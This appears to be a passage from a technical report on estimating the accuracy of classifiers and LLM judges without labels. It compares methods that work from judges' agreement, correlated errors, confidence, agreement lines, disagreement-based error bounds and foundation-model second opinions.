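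The most general of these models comes from Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or labels other outputs. The Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets, gives the probability of a set of votes $J_1, \dots, J_K$, each 0 or 1, when the true class is $y$:

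$$P(J \mid y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h^{(y)}_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} W^{(y)}_{jk} J_j J_k\Big)$$

Here $h_j$ sets how readily judge $j$ votes 1, and $W_{jk}$ sets how strongly judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote 1 together. If every $W_{jk}$ is zero, the judges are conditionally independent. The model assumes that all dependence comes from pairwise interactions.

Counting unknowns, as Walter and Irwig did for independent raters, suggests that allowing arbitrary pairwise dependence raises the minimum number of judges from three to five. Each class has $K$ values of $h$ and $K(K-1)/2$ values of $W$, and the class frequency is also unknown. The votes provide $2^K - 1$ independent numbers. With four judges, there are 21 unknowns and only 15 numbers, while with five there are 31 of each. Meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

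The experiments used six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. The Ising model combined their votes into labels that were right 90 percent of the time on relevance, 79 percent on toxicity and 68 percent on summaries, compared with 82, 72 and 61 percent for weighted voting. These figures measure the accuracy of the combined labels, not of estimates of the judges' error rates. The paper's theory describes the best rule when the model's parameters are known, but does not show that fitting the model to unlabeled votes finds those parameters. The paper also recommends checking the fit on a small labeled set.

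### How often LLM judges err together

Agreement methods suit LLM judges because it is easy to collect votes from several models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In two datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the likelier of two explanations. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the truth.

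Kohli measures dependence by the effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the first dataset, MNLI, the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The other two datasets gave 2.4 and 2.5.

To measure how much shared errors reduce the majority's accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that had the same error patterns as the real ones at each level of difficulty but voted independently. On MNLI, the simulated majority was right on 94 percent of items, and the real majority was right on 72 percent. The gaps on the other two datasets were 14 and 8 points. When all nine real judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent.

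Some of the items are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may be a defensible reading that most annotators rejected. But ambiguity is not the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the MNLI items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

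Across these datasets and a fourth, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11 percent of the gap to the independent prediction. On MNLI, Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated judges. The Ising model's gains of 7 to 8 points over weighted voting seem to conflict with this, but Kohli did not test an Ising model, and the two papers used different tasks. The only method in Kohli's comparison that used the correlations was unstable, closing 21 percent of the gap on the fourth dataset but doing worse than majority voting on one of the others.

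Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower error correlation, 0.21, among ten judges choosing the better of two responses. This made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The judges were five small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini), each with two prompts. Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

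If each of those three models is 92 percent accurate and every pair has the average correlation, any two agree on about 93.5 percent of the items, and the three-classifier formula gives an accuracy of 97 percent. On a harder set of safety comparisons, the same models averaged 71 percent accuracy with a correlation of 0.60. The formula would give 91 percent there, almost the same mistake as in the invented example.

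A low correlation between judges' votes doesn't necessarily make their agreement reliable either. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on a fifth of the pairs. They chose pairs where judges with a bias toward one position already favored the response that the reversal made wrong. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which would suggest a more independent panel, but only 79 percent of the decisions supported by at least three quarters of the judges were now correct.

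### Ruling out accuracies by logic

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) presents a method that assumes nothing about how errors are related. It lists the combinations of accuracies that are arithmetically possible given the observed answers, rather than estimating the accuracies themselves.

Suppose two graders answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 30. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 30, so they have made at least 30 errors between them and can't both be more than 85 percent accurate. If every grader must be at least 90 percent accurate, this disagreement is enough to trigger an alarm, even if no one knows the correct answers. The alarm can't be false, regardless of the graders' training or shared habits, as long as the questions have correct answers.

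Corrada-Emmanuel's worked example uses 25 pairs of chatbot responses from MT-Bench, a benchmark for LLM judges. The two graders are GPT-4 and the combined vote of the benchmark's creators, and each answers "A", "B" or "tie" for every pair. The method uses only how often each grader gave each answer. The creators answered A 5 times, B 10 times and tie 10 times, and GPT-4 answered A 4 times, B 18 times and tie 3 times. The correct answers could have any of 351 combinations of A, B and tie totals, and for each combination the method works out how accurate the two graders could be on every type of answer. For example, if eight pairs were really ties, GPT-4 could have identified at most three of them.

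The paper reports that an alarm would go off for any required accuracy above 46 percent, which seems too low. If the correct answers were 6 A's, 15 B's and 4 ties, both graders could be right on at least two thirds of each type, so these counts should trigger an alarm only when the required accuracy is above about 67 percent.

Two graders who always agree must be equally accurate, but their accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because they may be making the same mistakes. The method therefore can't detect a fully shared error. In the blind-spot example, the two classifiers disagree 14.4 percent of the time, which implies only that their average error is at least 7.2 percent. Both the true 28 percent and the mistaken 8 percent are consistent with that.

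### A small set of trusted labels

Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting about 100 trusted labels, using them to measure the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes, and then deciding how to combine the votes. The benefit comes mainly from measuring the judges. When they used 100 labels to choose among voting rules, the gain over a fixed rule was 0.12 percentage points and could have been due to chance. On eight fact-checking datasets, the procedure chose a plain majority vote every time.

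Larger labeled sets can make even weak judges useful. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used half of each of four benchmarks to learn how far to trust each judge and to correct the resulting probabilities. On one benchmark with 174 judges, keeping every judge gave a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. Even a judge that is usually wrong provides information if there are labels to show this, because its votes can then be counted in reverse.

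Labeling 100 randomly chosen examples would be enough to show that the agreement formula overestimates the accuracy of the blind-spot classifiers. Each classifier's measured accuracy would usually fall between 63 and 81 percent, well below the formula's 92 percent.

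## Estimates from a model's confidence and from disagreement between models

The three-view method needs inputs that split into independent parts, but most neural networks mix all parts of the input in their early layers. Later work on neural networks has mostly dropped the views and relied instead on labeled data from the training distribution, which people who train a model usually hold back for validation. With this data, we can measure how the model's mistakes relate to quantities we can observe without labels, such as its confidence or its agreement with other models. The estimators below assume that some part of this relation still holds on the test distribution.

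### Counting low-confidence answers

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. The average confidence on the test inputs is an estimate of accuracy, but it is correct only if the model is calibrated on those inputs. Networks calibrated on the training distribution usually lose their calibration when the test distribution differs from it.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes a weaker assumption about the confidence values. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. The share of test inputs below the same threshold is the estimated error rate. For example, if the model is wrong on 10 percent of the validation examples, the threshold is set so that 10 percent of them fall below it. If 25 percent of the test inputs fall below that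 threshold, the estimated error rate is 25 percent.

The low-confidence answers don't have to be the wrong ones. The method only needs confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers to cancel out:

$$\text{true error} - \text{estimate} = P(\text{wrong, above threshold}) - P(\text{right, below threshold})$$

The choice of threshold makes confident mistakes and low-confidence correct answers equally common on the validation data. Suppose each makes up 4 percent of that data. If confident mistakes rise to 15 percent of the test inputs while low-confidence correct answers stay at 4 percent, an estimated error rate of 25 percent corresponds to a true error rate of 36 percent.

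Garg and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the share of low-confidence answers still matches the error rate after the data shift. A classifier uses one feature that always reveals the label and another that only tends to match it. All the mistakes and low-confidence answers come from inputs where the second feature disagrees with the label. When such inputs become more common, both grow in proportion, so the estimate stays correct. But if the largest values of the reliable feature disappear from the test data, the method can overestimate accuracy.

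The experiments covered blurred and noisy images, re-collected versions of standard test sets, sketches, satellite photos, microscope images of cells, product reviews and online comments. On most of these, the estimate was within five percentage points of the true accuracy on average, and Garg and colleagues report that it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The method did much worse when familiar classes contained new subgroups, such as when a model trained to recognize dogs using some breeds was tested on others. Its average error in these cases was 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset, though the earlier methods were off by more than 20.

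### A line through agreement rates

Miller and others compared many models' accuracy on the training distribution with their accuracy on a shifted one. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. This line can be used to predict a model's test accuracy from its validation accuracy, but fitting it requires test labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, that when the accuracies lie on a line, the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks lie on nearly the same line. Since agreement can be measured without labels, the accuracy line can be estimated without them too.

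The line is straight on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{test accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{validation accuracy}) + b$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the agreement rates and then applies them to the accuracies. For CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of a standard set of small photos, the fit gave $a = 0.857$ and $b = -0.205$. For a model with 95 percent validation accuracy, the estimated test accuracy is 88.6 percent, compared with 87.9 percent from the line through the true accuracies.

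A more accurate version also uses each model's agreement with the others on the test inputs. For every pair of models, it subtracts the pair's agreement from their average accuracy on the validation data, multiplies the difference by $a$, and adds the pair's agreement on the test data, all on the probit scale. This estimates the pair's average accuracy on the test data. With three or more models, these averages determine the individual accuracies.

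This version doesn't require independent errors, because the validation data show how much shared mistakes inflate agreement. But shared mistakes have to inflate agreement similarly on the test data. Suppose the three classifiers in the earlier blind-spot example had no blind spot on the validation data and were each 90 percent accurate there. With a slope of 1, the method would estimate their test accuracy at 92 percent, when the true figure is 72 percent.

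Baek and colleagues compared their method with average thresholded confidence on the same models. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Test data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| ImageNetV2 (re-collected photos) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Satellite photos | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Tumor tissue | 11.9 | 5.5 |
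| Wildlife camera photos | 12.1 | 5.0 |

The pattern does not hold on the last two datasets. Models with the same validation accuracy on tumor tissue differ widely in test accuracy, and the agreement rates scatter too. The evaluator can see this scatter in agreement without labels and take it as a warning. The new method still beat thresholded confidence there, but on the wildlife photos plain average confidence did slightly better than both, with an error of 4.5 points.

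The agreement line matches the accuracy line only for neural networks. With random forests, nearest-neighbor classifiers and other older model types, the agreement rates may still form a line, but it differs from the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues don't explain why. The method also needs a collection of models, though copies saved during a single training run can be enough. With these copies, the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

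### An upper bound from a critic

An estimate that is accurate on average can still be far too optimistic in a particular case. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore look for an upper bound on the error rate instead. Let $D(f, g)$ be the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree, and let $y^*$ be the rule that gives the true labels. A model's error rate is its disagreement with $y^*$, so

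$$R_{\text{test}}(f) = R_{\text{train}}(f) + \big[D_{\text{test}}(f, y^*) - D_{\text{train}}(f, y^*)\big]$$

We can't measure the bracket, because $y^*$ is unknown on the test data. The method replaces $y^*$ with a critic $g$, a second classifier trained to agree with the model on inputs from the training distribution and to disagree with it on test inputs. If the critic's bracket is at least as large as the true one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

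$$R_{\text{test}}(f) \le \hat R_{\text{train}}(f) + \hat D_{\text{test}}(f, g) - \hat D_{\text{train}}(f, g) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{train}} + 4n_{\text{test}})\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{train}}\,n_{\text{test}}}}$$

The hats mark values measured on samples of $n_{\text{train}}$ held-out labeled examples and $n_{\text{test}}$ unlabeled ones. Suppose the model's error rate is 10 percent on the training distribution, and the critic disagrees with it on 5 percent of the training-distribution inputs and 30 percent of the test inputs. With 10,000 examples of each kind and 95 percent confidence, the last term is 2.7 points. The bound is 10 + 30 − 5 + 2.7, or about 38 percent.

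A critic that could be any function might agree with the model on every training input and disagree on every test input, making the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only critics that are linear functions of the model's internal features or of its raw class scores. They then assume that the model's disagreement with the true labels rises from training to test data by no more than its disagreement with the critic they find. As they point out, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. The bound is therefore no more reliable than the assumption, and the evidence for it is mostly experimental.

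They tested it on 11 image datasets with an allowed failure rate of 1 percent. When computed from class scores, the bound held for 98.9 percent of the shifts and differed from the true error rate by 15 points on average. When computed from all the internal features, it always held, but the average difference was 28 points. Average thresholded confidence was off by 6.7 points, but its estimated error rate was at least as high as the true rate in only 30 percent of cases. An estimator that missed equally often in both directions would do so in about half. Three other estimators did so in 12 to 26 percent. All of these estimators tended to overstate accuracy more as the true error rate rose, so they were least reliable under the largest shifts.

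These figures exclude models built with domain-adversarial training, which pushes a model to represent training and test inputs alike. This removes the differences that let a critic agree with the model on one set and disagree with it on the other. Rosenfeld and Garg expected the bounds to be less reliable for these models, and the class-score bound held only 75 percent of the time.

A good critic is also hard to find. Disagreement is a count, which gradient-based training can't optimize directly, so the critic is trained to minimize a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that with more than two classes, minimizing this loss can produce the wrong critic even with unlimited data. With ten classes, the problem affects inputs that are between 1 and 1.8 times as common in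 the test distribution as in training. The critic should disagree with the model on these inputs, but minimizing the surrogate loss makes it agree. The measured disagreement is then too small, and the bound can fall below the true error rate.

Marchant and colleagues' replacement loss depends only on the probability that the critic gives to the model's chosen class. Training the critic with this loss produced the largest disagreement gap in almost 80 percent of 130 combinations of shift and model. The researchers also present a proof that the loss is consistent, meaning that minimizing it leads to the best critic in the limit, but the result seems to need an extra condition. For example, with three classes and an input that is 11 percent more common in the test distribution, a critic that gives the model's class 47 percent and the other two 26 percent each minimizes the loss, yet it still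 agrees with the model. In the experiments, when the bound's stated failure rate was small, the bound failed more often than that rate with either loss.

All three approaches fail on the spam filter example from the start of the report. When newsletters start to count as spam, the filter's confidence and its agreement with other filters don't change, and no critic can treat the new emails differently from the old ones. So the two estimates stay at the old error rate, and the bound stays close to it.

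### What the newer estimators add

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method. On re-collected versions of CIFAR-10, average thresholded confidence was off by about 3 points in Garg and colleagues' tests. It was off by 12 to 13 points in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose tests included models saved partway through training. The errors below are therefore comparable only within a single paper.

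Li and colleagues use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to check the original model's predictions. Their method, FRAP, classifies the same test images with CLIP or SigLIP, two models that match images to text. It rescales the foundation model's probabilities to resemble the original model's, then averages the two predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. It scores each image by how closely the original model's prediction matches this average. FRAP then estimates the original model's error in the same way as average thresholded confidence, using this score in place of confidence.

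The table shows errors in percentage points, averaged over the 18 test settings. Confidence optimal transport, a 2023 method, measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from a reference mix of classes.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.5 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 7.7 |
| The same, with a threshold | 6.7 |
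| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.3 |
| FRAP with SigLIP and a fixed scale | 5.7 |
| FRAP with random predictions as the second opinion | 8.1 |

On this benchmark, the best result improves on the 2022 method by about three points. Not all of FRAP's gain comes from the foundation model, since replacing its predictions with random ones still gave a slightly lower error than thresholded confidence. The rescaling step helped a little with CLIP, but with SigLIP it did worse than a fixed scale.

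FRAP with CLIP was best in only 6 of the 18 settings. It did well on new subgroups within familiar classes, where its estimates were off by 5 to 7 points, compared with 7 to 11 for thresholded confidence. On handwritten digits it was off by 12 points, while average confidence was off by 2. Li and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the limits of the foundation model and leave open how to choose a suitable one. Comparing a model with a second one also helps less if both make the same mistakes, as LLM judges from different companies often do.

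*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy from the original model's raw class scores, because the usual conversion to probabilities discards their overall level. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give the same probabilities as 12 and 11. A single confidence threshold also treats all classes alike, although 90 percent confidence may be trustworthy for one class and not for another. ALSA uses labeled validation data to learn a set of reference points among the scores. Each point raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby prediction is correct, and the accuracy estimate is the average of these chances over the test inputs. However, ALSA measures nearness by direction alone, so it ignores the overall size of the scores, which the probabilities partly preserve.

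ALSA was more accurate than average thresholded confidence on photos of office objects from different sources, where it was off by 8 points instead of 42, and on Amazon reviews, where it was off by 1 point instead of 6. But it was less accurate on noisy and blurred CIFAR images and on ImageNetV2, where it was off by 3.2 points instead of 0.8. ALSA assumes that predictions with scores in a given region are as likely to be correct on the new data as on the validation data. If a shift moves wrong answers into a region where the validation answers were right, ALSA treats them as probably correct.

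The spread of predictions over classes is another signal. A model that confidently labels nearly every wildlife photo "deer" has probably failed, but you couldn't tell from its confidence alone. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures of confidence, spread or both. The most successful was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a table with one row of class probabilities per input. Scaled to a maximum of 1, it equals 1 for a two-class model that is certain of every answer and uses both classes equally. It is 0.71 if the model is certain but always picks the same class, and 0.5 if the model gives both classes 50 percent every time.

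Across four groups of image tests, a linear fit to the nuclear norm explained 98 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 89 percent for average thresholded confidence. These figures measure correlation, not the error of an estimate. Estimating accuracy from the norm requires some labeled test sets, such as artificially corrupted images, to fit the line. The norm is also less reliable when some classes are much more common than others, because even a perfect model would then predict those classes much more often.

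The largest reported gain comes from learning the estimator itself. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network, MetaEvaluator, on many models whose accuracy on many datasets is known. Its inputs are three measures of the distance between a model's internal outputs on its training data and on the test data, plus a short list of numbers specific to the model. For a new model, the method fits only this list on labeled reference datasets, then estimates the model's accuracy on the unlabeled data.

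Pham and colleagues report an average error of 3.8 points on image classification, compared with 17.5 for average thresholded confidence. On turning questions into database queries, the errors were 3.7 and 17.7 points. Part of the difference comes from labels on other datasets, since averaging a model's known accuracies on the most similar labeled datasets gave an error of 9.7 points on both tasks.

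For models that expose only their text output, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the distances come from a separate text encoder. The average error was 4.7 points. The method uses the model's outputs on its own training data, which outsiders don't have for these models, so they would need a substitute. The estimator also assumes that distance and accuracy are related in the new setting much as they were in the reference datasets.
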